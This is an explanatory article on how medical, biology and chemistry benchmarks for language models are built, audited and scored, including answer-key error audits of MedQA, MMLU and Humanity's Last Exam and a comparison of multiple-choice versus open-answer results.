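# Benchmarks for biomedical and chemistry language models: what exam questions and literature-retrieval tasks measure, and what they miss

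## What these benchmarks are and what their scores are used for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. The models here are language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to text from a user. In medicine, biology and chemistry, most benchmarks for these models consist of questions, many of them from examinations written for people. This practice is common outside science too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for all kinds of language models and found that 38.2% reused human exams or earlier benchmarks.

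A benchmark score measures how many questions a model got right. The claims people base on it are usually much broader, such as that the model has medical knowledge or reasons like a physician.

### From one question to a score

Researchers call one question in a benchmark an item. Here is an invented item in the style of a medical licensing exam:

> A 58-year-old man has had a dry cough for six weeks. He has never smoked, and he has no fever, heartburn or nasal symptoms. He began taking lisinopril for high blood pressure two months ago. His lungs are clear on examination and a chest X-ray is normal. Which of the following is the best next step?
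>
> (A) Prescribe azithromycin
> (B) Replace lisinopril with losartan
> (C) Order a CT scan of the chest
> (D) Prescribe an inhaled corticosteroid

The text down to the question mark is the stem. The key, the answer recorded as correct, is B, because lisinopril belongs to a class of blood-pressure drugs that often cause a dry cough, and losartan rarely causes one. The other three options are distractors, each matching a mistake that someone with partial knowledge might make. Here the mistakes are taking the cough for an infection, a tumour or asthma.

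To test a model, a program sends it the stem and the options and tells it to choose one letter. The program then finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the key. The score is the percentage of questions on which the two match. Blind guessing among four options earns about 25%. Finding the letter takes some care. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their grader was rejecting correct answers because of how models formatted them. They rewrote it to accept the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

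In an open-response question, the model sees no options and writes its own answer, so in the example it would have to think on its own of changing the drug. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. In a retrieval task, the model must find the document or database record that contains the answer.

### The main families

The best-known exam set is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), along with two sets in Chinese. A typical question describes a patient in a long paragraph and asks for the diagnosis, the treatment or the underlying mechanism. Most published MedQA scores are based on the 1,273 English questions in the test portion. Jin, Pan and colleagues intended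 models to search a collection of 18 medical textbooks for the answers, but later testers have mostly tested models closed-book.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with about 194,000 questions from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for those exams. The questions cover 21 subjects and are much shorter, with stems averaging about 13 words, and most test a single fact.

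Specialists write the questions for a second family of benchmarks from scratch. GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a web search will not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Scores like these, from a stated group of people answering the same questions under stated conditions, are called human baselines. ChemBench, by Mirza and colleagues, has 2,634 chemistry questions, most of them multiple choice. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can often answer multiple-choice questions by elimination.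 It also notes that o1 scores only 64% on ChemBench, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, although o1 was trained to reason at length before answering.

Research tasks come closer to scientists' everyday work. For PubMedQA, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, and removed the conclusion from each abstract. The model reads the rest of the abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The set has 1,000 expert-labelled items, on which a single person scored 78% and a program that always answered yes would score 55.2%. PubMedQA tests reading but not literature search, because the model gets the abstract with the question.

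*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), from the research organisation FutureHouse, also tests whether models can find information. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories. Some require a fact from a particular paper, its supplementary files or a database. Others concern figures, tables, DNA sequences and faulty laboratory protocols, and 41 are multi-step problems in molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA so that a cell will copy them). All are multiple choice, because Rodriques did not trust models to grade free answers in most categories. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks and mostly drops the multiple-choice format.

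### MedQA scores since 2020

When Jin, Pan and colleagues released MedQA, their best system answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. By 2022 the best score was 50.3%, from a model specially trained for the task. The same year, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* reported 60.2% for Codex, a general model, just above the human passing score of 60%. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues) reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM. Five months later, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

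After that, there was little room for improvement. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports 90.2% for GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method and 96.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview with a simple prompt. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal) tested fourteen models, and the best two tied at 94.7%, or 1,205 of the 1,273 questions. That is well above the 87% the paper gives for human experts, but below o1-preview's score. A test the following month, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86%, less than a percentage point above o1-preview's result from two years earlier.

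This is saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between the models. The independent tester Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models for that reason, and its archived *MedQA* page still lists o1 first, at 96.52%. Part of the rise may also come from contamination, meaning that benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data or search results, since the questions have been public for years.

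### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to advertise their models. The startup OpenEvidence says that its model got every question on the US medical licensing exam right (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*). The title of Kang and Dulout (2026), *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA*, is a sales claim based on 500 sampled questions. They were responding to a paper in *Nature Medicine* that had concluded, partly from MedQA, that two specialised clinical tools did worse than general-purpose models. Research papers can sound similar. Singhal, Tu and colleagues described Med-PaLM 2 as a sign of "rapid progress towards physician-level performance", though they also had physicians compare the model's answers with physician-written answers to consumer questions.

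Researchers and hospitals use scores to choose a tool. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models to find out, among other things, whether medical versions beat general ones and how much performance is lost with a smaller model. Nananukul and Kejriwal considered hospitals that cannot send patient data outside and need a model small enough to run on their own machines. The smaller models in their test scored from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA, so the choice matters a good deal. Such a hospital needs less from a benchmark than an advertiser does, because only the ranking of the models has to hold for its own work, and it can test the top two or three itself. Some researchers also train models on benchmark questions, rewarding correct answers, and eight of the 30 benchmarks in Medmarks include separate questions for this purpose. This training can raise a model's score without making it any better at the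 work the benchmark is meant to represent.

AI developers also use benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone cause biological or chemical harm. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of one model, uses the literature questions in LAB-Bench to measure biological knowledge. The assessors ran the questions twice, once closed-book and once with a search tool that contained all the source papers. Both times the model did no better than open models of similar ability. This is reassuring if one accepts that a model adds little danger when anyone can already download an equally capable one.

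In a safety assessment, a low score is the welcome result, so the more serious error is a benchmark that understates a model's ability. This can happen if the testers leave out a tool that a determined user would have. For the buyer of a medical product, the greater risk is being misled by a benchmark that overstates ability.

### Construct, content and criterion validity

All these users draw conclusions about something that the benchmark does not measure directly. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and depression, and *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) borrows their concepts. Its running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. Researchers cannot measure depression directly, as they can temperature, so they had to collect evidence that the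 questionnaire tracks it. In the paper's analogy, the language model corresponds to the patient, and an ability such as diagnostic reasoning corresponds to depression.

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. If a developer offers MedQA as a test of diagnostic reasoning, models that rank higher on it should also be better at diagnosing real patients, but they need not be better at unrelated work such as summarising records. A model that picked option B in the example above only because "lisinopril" and "dry cough" so often appear together in medical writing would earn the point without any diagnostic reasoning.

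Content validity is how well a test's questions represent the whole field they are meant to cover. A 1982 study that Alaa and colleagues cite found that the Beck inventory fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation entirely. A medical benchmark can have similar gaps. If nearly all its questions are about diagnosis, a high score is weak evidence that a model can manage treatment or spot a dangerous side effect. A hospital could look for these gaps by comparing the conditions and tasks in the questions with those in its own patients' records.

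Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For the Beck inventory, the outcome might be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at the same time, or a suicide attempt years later. For MedQA, an obvious outcome is correct diagnosis of real patients. Alaa and colleagues tried a comparison of this sort on hospital records and found that MedQA was a poor predictor.

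Many test theorists now follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating content and criterion evidence as parts of construct validity. On this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the questions themselves, so the same MedQA result can be good evidence that a model has learned textbook medicine but weak evidence that it can care for a patient. Papers also use the terms differently. Bean and colleagues use "predictive validity" when the outcome is in the future and reserve "criterion validity" for agreement with tests of similar things.

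Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. The other 40% relied on real hospital data. Selecting papers by citations favours older ones, so the sample will have missed some of the recent move towards other kinds of test. Evidence of validity is patchy well beyond medicine. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, which could include authors' own arguments that their design was realistic.

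### Why an exam for people may not suit a model

Licensing exams have worked reasonably well for people. Examiners have refined them over decades based on how candidates perform, and researchers have studied how USMLE scores relate to doctors' later professional success. Alaa and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that the exam is a proxy, a check that a person has the minimum knowledge needed to practise, and that there is no compelling reason to expect the proxy to work for a language model.

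In people, exam knowledge tends to come with other skills. Candidates for the Indian exams behind MedMCQA must have a medical degree, and someone who knows that lisinopril causes a cough has very probably also learned to ask a coughing patient about medication. The exam therefore does not have to test whether they would ask, and the question stem in the example above already gives the patient's medication. A language model can learn the fact from text without learning to ask, in which case its score is not evidence that it has the other skills.

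Singhal, Azizi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in 2022. Flan-PaLM had the best MedQA score at the time and was above the pass mark, but clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long answers to consumers' health questions to be in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of answers by clinicians. They judged that 29.7% of the model's answers could lead to harm, against 6.5% of the clinicians'. Light further training on a handful of examples raised agreement with consensus to 92.6% and reduced potentially harmful answers to 5.8%. The model is old and the study was a pilot, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the original gap between exam score and quality of advice would be unusual in a doctor.

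Exam writers also leave out whatever people find easy. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good result does not show that a model can handle large ones. Human exams also don't repeat a question in several wordings, although a small change of wording can alter a model's answer. An examiner can assume that a doctor who gets the lisinopril question right would still do so if the patient were 61 and the sentences came in a different order, but this has to be tested with a model.

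## Choosing the questions and checking the answer key

Anyone who builds a benchmark must first decide what work the score should represent, and describe that work specifically enough to draw questions from it. "Answering the messages that patients send to a general practice" is better than "medical knowledge" because a clinician can break it into parts: new symptoms, test results, repeat prescriptions, side effects and occasional messages from people in danger. The builder then collects questions for each part, with a minimum number for the rare but serious ones. Experts write or review the questions, and other experts audit the answer key before anyone publishes a score. Many builders skip some of these steps. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

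### Measuring coverage

Builders of medical benchmarks can start from an existing list of tasks. For *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks in 22 groups under five headings: clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration. Licensing-exam questions belong almost entirely under clinical decisions. To cover all 22 groups, Bedi and colleagues needed 35 benchmarks, 18 of which they had to put together themselves.

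To measure coverage, researchers label every question by category, calculate each category's share, and compare the shares with those in the real work. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18,707 consumer health questions in six public benchmarks. A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled 16 features of each question, including the patient's age group, the question's purpose and any test results it contained. Two physicians checked the labels on 80 questions and judged 97% of those labels reasonable.

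Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions and imaging reports in 3.8%. Text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary, appeared in only 0.6%, or 110 questions. Questions about managing a long-term illness made up 5.5%, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but 62 of these were posts from a medical forum, and only nine were in the newer benchmarks that imitate conversations with a chatbot or use data from wearable devices.

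Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. People may well ask a chatbot about a new rash but ask their doctor about their blood-pressure tablets, so a chatbot benchmark need not match the mix of office visits. Logs of real conversations would be a better comparison. The finding that only 4.6% of questions concern older adults is also weak, because it counts only questions that mention or hint at age. The figures for test results and records do not have this problem, because the text of a question shows whether it contains a lab report. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence of whether models do worse on the missing kinds of question. A hospital that wants a tool to explain lab results should ask for the score on those 981 questions alone, because they hardly affect the overall figure.

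### Where the questions come from

Existing exams are the easiest source of questions, because professional examiners have already written them and the benchmark's builder only has to copy them. The benchmark's coverage then follows the exam syllabus, and many of its faults come from the copying. Warner and colleagues had a practising physician read samples from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and many of the questions were garbled or impossible to answer. One MedQA question depends on an electrocardiogram that the dataset does not include. A dental question asks for the right blade angle, but its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D. Another question begins "Sho structured primi gravida", which was probably once "short-statured primigravida", meaning a short woman in her first pregnancy.

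Commissioning experts costs more. Humanity's Last Exam, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how the organisers attracted nearly 1,000 contributors by offering co-authorship and a prize pool of $500,000. That comes to $200 for each published question, before the cost of reviewing. In principle a benchmark builder can commission questions on any subject, but in an open call the contributors choose what to write about. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11% and chemistry 7%, so the overall score is a poor measure of biomedical ability. Each answer in the key also begins as one specialist's opinion, often on a point that few others can check.

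An expert can write a question template such as "What dose of [drug] does the patient take?", and a program can then fill it in from thousands of patient records with almost no extra work per question. The questions cover only what the templates cover. emrQA is an early dataset of this kind. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that most of emrQA's questions read well, but most of its answers about medication were broken sentences or included unnecessary text. One question was about the patient's "low history", presumably because the program had put the wrong word in the template.

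Errors can also enter when software works out the key. MedCalc tests whether models can calculate clinical scores from patient notes, and its builders used a language model to help derive the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that five copies of an AI auditor checked all 1,047 test questions, and at least four of the five flagged 279 keys, or 26.6%. Common suspected causes were misreading a value in the note and combining the values incorrectly. Reviewers agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they examined, but seven is too few to show how many of the 279 are real errors. Mistakes in a scoring formula are easier to fix than human slips because correcting the formula removes the mistake from every question that uses it.

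### How experts check one another's questions

GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, is the best-known example of careful review. A specialist writes a question and explains why the key is right and the distractors are wrong. Another specialist in the same field answers it without seeing the key, then reads the explanation and suggests changes. The writer revises the question, and a further specialist answers the new version. Finally, three experts from other fields try it, with web search but no language models. To encourage questions that were both clear and hard, writers earned bonuses when specialists got their questions right and when outsiders got them wrong. The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the key and most of the outsiders failed.

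Making reviewers answer first is the most useful part of this procedure, because a reviewer who has already read a confident explanation can easily accept it without checking. The specialists scored 65%, or 74% when Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised after seeing the explanation. In the remaining quarter of cases, the specialist gave a different answer from the key and did not clearly concede a mistake. Some of those questions are probably faulty, and others may lie outside the reviewer's narrow speciality.

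Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam mostly read submissions instead. One to three people with graduate degrees scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements, then organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a news report on a later audit, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

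They also had a harder job than GPQA's reviewers, because the organisers only sent them questions that leading models had failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through this filter. Questions with wrong keys nearly always get through, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 190. If it also keeps all 50 faulty ones, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240) before any human reviewer has seen them.

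### What audits of answer keys have found

FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research, using human reviewers and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, and it released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) revised the exam's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that September and put the error rate at 18% after their own checks. The estimates may differ partly because FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as wrong ones. Even 18% is high for a test that people use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points. Zhai, Wang and colleagues have since rechecked the exam to verify its questions and revise the faulty ones in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

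MedQA has held up better. Its most thorough audit is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on a medical model called Med-Gemini. At least three US physicians answered each test question, judged whether the answer key was correct and noted any missing information. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of three from the physicians who had reviewed each question and counted a fault only when all three agreed. By that rule, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% had more than one right answer.

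Those figures add up to about 7%, but they depend heavily on the voting rule. When only a majority of the committee had to agree, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. Interpreting an error rate from an audit like this therefore requires knowing how many experts had to agree. The model's score changed less, rising from 91.1% to 91.8% under the strict rule and to 92.9% under the looser one.

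An expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, and GPT-4's earlier answers to 80% of these had not matched the key. When both clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was just difficult, the key was wrong, or the clinicians were applying British standards to an American exam. Auditors should therefore know the medical practice that the exam assumes, as Google's US physicians did, and give a reason for each objection so that others can check it.

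Careless copying can do far more damage. MMLU is a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students helped collect from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key matched it. They also looked up the original source where possible. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

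In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including 33 with a wrong answer key and 14 that were unclear. Many of the wrong keys were on fairly simple questions, which suggests errors in copying them from the textbook. Three annotators measured how consistently they identified faults using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.67 for virology and 0.95 for college chemistry, so the count of faulty virology questions is somewhat less certain.

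Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions but first on the sound ones. This overstates the change, because the 16th place comes from a long public leaderboard and the first place is a four-way tie among only ten models. Only 43 sound questions were left, so the gap between the lowest of the ten scores (86%) and the highest (93%) is just three questions. The rise in scores is much better evidence that the faulty questions mattered. All ten models had scored between 55% and 60% on the original set, so a reader would have thought them poor at virology when most of the trouble was in the answer keys.

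### Using models to find suspect questions

Expert audits are slow, so auditors can start with questions where good models agree with one another and disagree with the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested their twelve main models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam. All twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same option instead of the key. MedMCQA had 48 of the 107, some with corrupted text, and PubMedQA had 42, many of which depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". On one PubMedQA question, all twelve models answered no when asked whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is on its own an adequate measure of how stroke patients fare, but the key is yes.

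Models trained on much the same web text can share a mistake, and Nananukul and Kejriwal say only that these questions deserve review. They also had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge 612 answer keys without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then examined each objection. Objections held up for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of 60 randomly chosen questions that every model had answered correctly. Only 18 of the 65 had plainly wrong keys, and most of the others were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. Removing all 125 suspect questions raised every model's score by two to three points but left the ranking almost unchanged.

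BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, checks for badly written questions using 19 rules that educators apply to their own exams. For instance, the stem should state the question clearly, every distractor should be plausible, and the grammar of the options should not give away the answer. For each rule, a language model gets a definition and six examples, three good and three bad, and classifies the question as following or breaking the rule.

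Another part of the toolkit checks for options that give the answer away. Three models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. BenchMarker flags the item if they pick the correct answer but guess the wrong question. If they guess the right question, the item passes, because they have in effect answered the question as intended. The invented lisinopril item would probably pass, because inferring the patient's cough from "replace lisinopril with losartan", a chest scan and an inhaler takes some medical knowledge. BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of each question to check for contamination.

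Balepur and colleagues tested the toolkit on twelve benchmarks, none of them a medical exam set. Models scored lower on questions with several writing errors, and removing flawed questions changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. They also found that repairs can introduce new faults. A language model wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and some of these were implausible while others were correct answers.

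BenchMarker's verdicts need checking, though. With GPT-5 as the judge, it agreed with human annotators on 81% of decisions about writing errors in research benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.50. On exams written for students, including some in health sciences, agreement was 87%, but flaws were so rare that a program that never flagged anything would have reached 93%. BenchMarker is therefore useful for choosing which questions a person should reread, but not reliable enough for deleting them automatically. A clearly written question with a wrong answer key can also pass, so the builder still needs experts to check the facts.

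### A worked audit

Most builders can afford to have experts check only a sample of the questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) provides real numbers for a sample of about 100. Its researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose recorded answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. If the 99 were a random sample from a much larger pool, the calculation would go like this:

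- Observed error rate: 16 ÷ 99 = 16.2%
- Standard error: √(0.162 × 0.838 ÷ 99) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points
- 95% range: 16.2% ± 1.96 × 3.7 points, or roughly 9% to 23%

The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 10% to 25%. Checking four times as many questions would make the range about half as wide.

However, the researchers left out questions with images, multiple-choice questions and questions that only required recalling a fact, so the 99 questions were not a random sample of the exam. At most, the range applies to similar multi-step physics problems, not to the chemistry questions. A builder who wants an error rate for each subject has to draw a random sample from each, as Gema and colleagues did.

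When a check finds no errors, three divided by the number of questions checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 found nothing wrong with the 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, so even if its judgements were all correct, the error rate among such questions could be as high as 5%. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of keys are wrong, experts would have to check about 300 random questions and find no errors.

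## Multiple choice or open answers

Benchmark builders have to decide whether to show the model the answer options. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade and leave little room for dispute about which are correct. But a doctor or patient who asks a model for help rarely has four candidate answers to give it. In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported that twelve models averaged 82.3% on medical exam questions with the options and 50.9% on the same questions without them. Other researchers have found differences of only a few points, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how researchers converted the questions to open-ended form and graded the answers.

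### How a model can reach the right option

In the invented question about the man with a dry cough, the options are an antibiotic, a switch from lisinopril to losartan, a CT scan and an inhaled steroid. A model that has learned that lisinopril causes coughs can work out the answer before reading the options. A model that has not made the connection can still rule out wrong options, since the lack of fever makes an infection unlikely and clear lungs count against asthma. It might also recognise the right answer when it reads it, if the words "replace lisinopril with losartan" prompt it to link the drug to the cough when it would not have done so otherwise.

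Wrong options are harder to eliminate when they resemble the correct answer. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) sorts exam questions into bands by how hard they proved in practice. In the second-easiest band, a typical question makes the diagnosis obvious and asks for something one step beyond it, such as which chemical messenger builds up in an asthmatic who is sensitive to aspirin. The wrong options are other substances from the same family, so a candidate cannot rule them out by type alone.

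The wording of the options sometimes gives away the answer. Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs*, lists "convergence" among the classic faults. It occurs when a writer makes distractors by changing one part of the correct answer at a time. If the options include "losartan once daily", "losartan twice daily" and "amlodipine once daily", a candidate who knows no medicine can pick the first because both of its parts appear twice. A model can also guess when the wording gives no clue.

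### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score *p* is:

p = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for *s* gives the standard correction:

s = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

For a score of 82.3% with four options, the corrected score is (4 × 0.823 − 1)/3 = 0.764, or about 76%. Blind guessing would have added about 6 points. The correction is larger for weaker models. It lowers a score of 62.8% by 12 points, to 50.4%, but a score of 94.7% by less than 2. It never changes the ranking of models that took the same test and answered every question.

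The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options, so it ignores elimination. If a model could always rule out two wrong options when it did not know the answer, it would be guessing between the remaining two. With *k* = 2, a score of 82.3% corresponds to knowing 64.6% of the answers. To measure what a model can produce unaided, a builder has to remove the options.

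### The same questions without their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. The main group had twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. They added two open models of known size to check the comparison between small and large models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested each model in three settings. In the first, the model received the question and the options. In the second, it received only the question and wrote its own answer, which another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared with the text of the correct option. In the third, it received only the options and tried to reconstruct the question, to test whether it had encountered the question before. They left PubMedQA out of the last two settings because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding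 them changes nothing. The comparison therefore uses 2,576 questions.

The table shows the results for the main group. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The token figures are the recorded totals divided by the number of questions.

| Model | With options (%) | Without (%) | Fall (points) | Tokens per question, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 1,620 / 490 |
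| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 1,890 / 900 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 1,680 / 400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 2,620 / 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 1,890 / 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 1,950 / 1,270 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 1,820 / 570 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 1,870 / 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 1,690 / 390 |
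| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 5,730 / 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 1,620 / 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 1,810 / 210 |

Every model did much worse without the answer options. The average score fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA and from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA. The two MedGemma models, which Google specialised for medicine, lost the most. The four leading models kept their order, but MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth place to eighth. The average gap between a developer's larger and smaller models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so a hospital that compares models by multiple choice alone may underestimate how much worse a smaller model performs.

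Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects use of the options rather than medical knowledge. Blind guessing explains only about 6 points of the 31-point fall on the open version, and even perfect elimination of two distractors would explain only about 18. Use of the options would explain the whole fall only if the models picked the right one on about 64% of the questions they could not answer unaided. This is possible, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but faults in the open version would also lower its scores.

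### How much of the fall comes from the conversion

Some stems can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA question in the study begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", but many statements about that tooth are true. When Pal and colleagues sorted a random quarter of MedMCQA by the reasoning required, they included a category for questions that require comparing the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not describe a step for removing such questions.

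In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge whether each question could stand without its options, and dropped those that could not. They kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA, a loss of about 28%. Nananukul and Kejriwal drew their 1,000 MedMCQA questions from the same 4,183, so about 280 of them probably could not stand alone. If models got 76% of these right with the options and none without, that would explain about 8 of the 31 points. It would explain almost none of the fall on MedQA, where nearly every question can stand alone.

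Grading is a more likely cause there. The answer key for the cough question is "replace lisinopril with losartan". A model might write "stop lisinopril", or suggest valsartan, a drug of the same class as losartan. Either would be sensible advice, but a grader that looks for a match with the key could reject both.

To check their grader, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a veterinarian to review 50 of its verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. By the rule of three from the previous section, up to about 12% of rejections could still be wrong, which would be worth up to 6 points. The veterinarian also saw the grader's verdict and reason before judging, which makes agreement easier. A rejection can also be correct under the grading rule, because the answer differs from the key, even when a physician would accept the answer.

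The models may also have reasoned less without the options. On average they used about 2,180 tokens per question with the options and 690 without. The three models whose scores fell most, the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B, used roughly nine to eleven times fewer tokens without the options, while the reduction was less than fivefold for all the others. These counts include the instructions and the question, which were shorter in the open setting, so they exaggerate the change in reasoning. Switching off Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning mode lowered its multiple-choice score by only about 3 points, although the drop could be larger when the model has to find the answer itself. Still, the pattern weakens the suggestion that medical training makes models rely more on the options.

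### Smaller differences in other studies

Cocchieri and colleagues used a different procedure to test three of the models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, with questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.1% with the options and 83.3% without, whereas in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test it fell from 84.0% to 56.8%. MedGemma 4B, which lost 40 points in the other test, did better without the options, at 69.9% against 64.6%. Among the stronger models, GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 85.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 84.6%.

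Part of the difference comes from the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues dropped questions that couldn't be answered without their options, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each question so that "which of the following" became an open question. MMLU's questions were also easier for the models than those in the other two sets.

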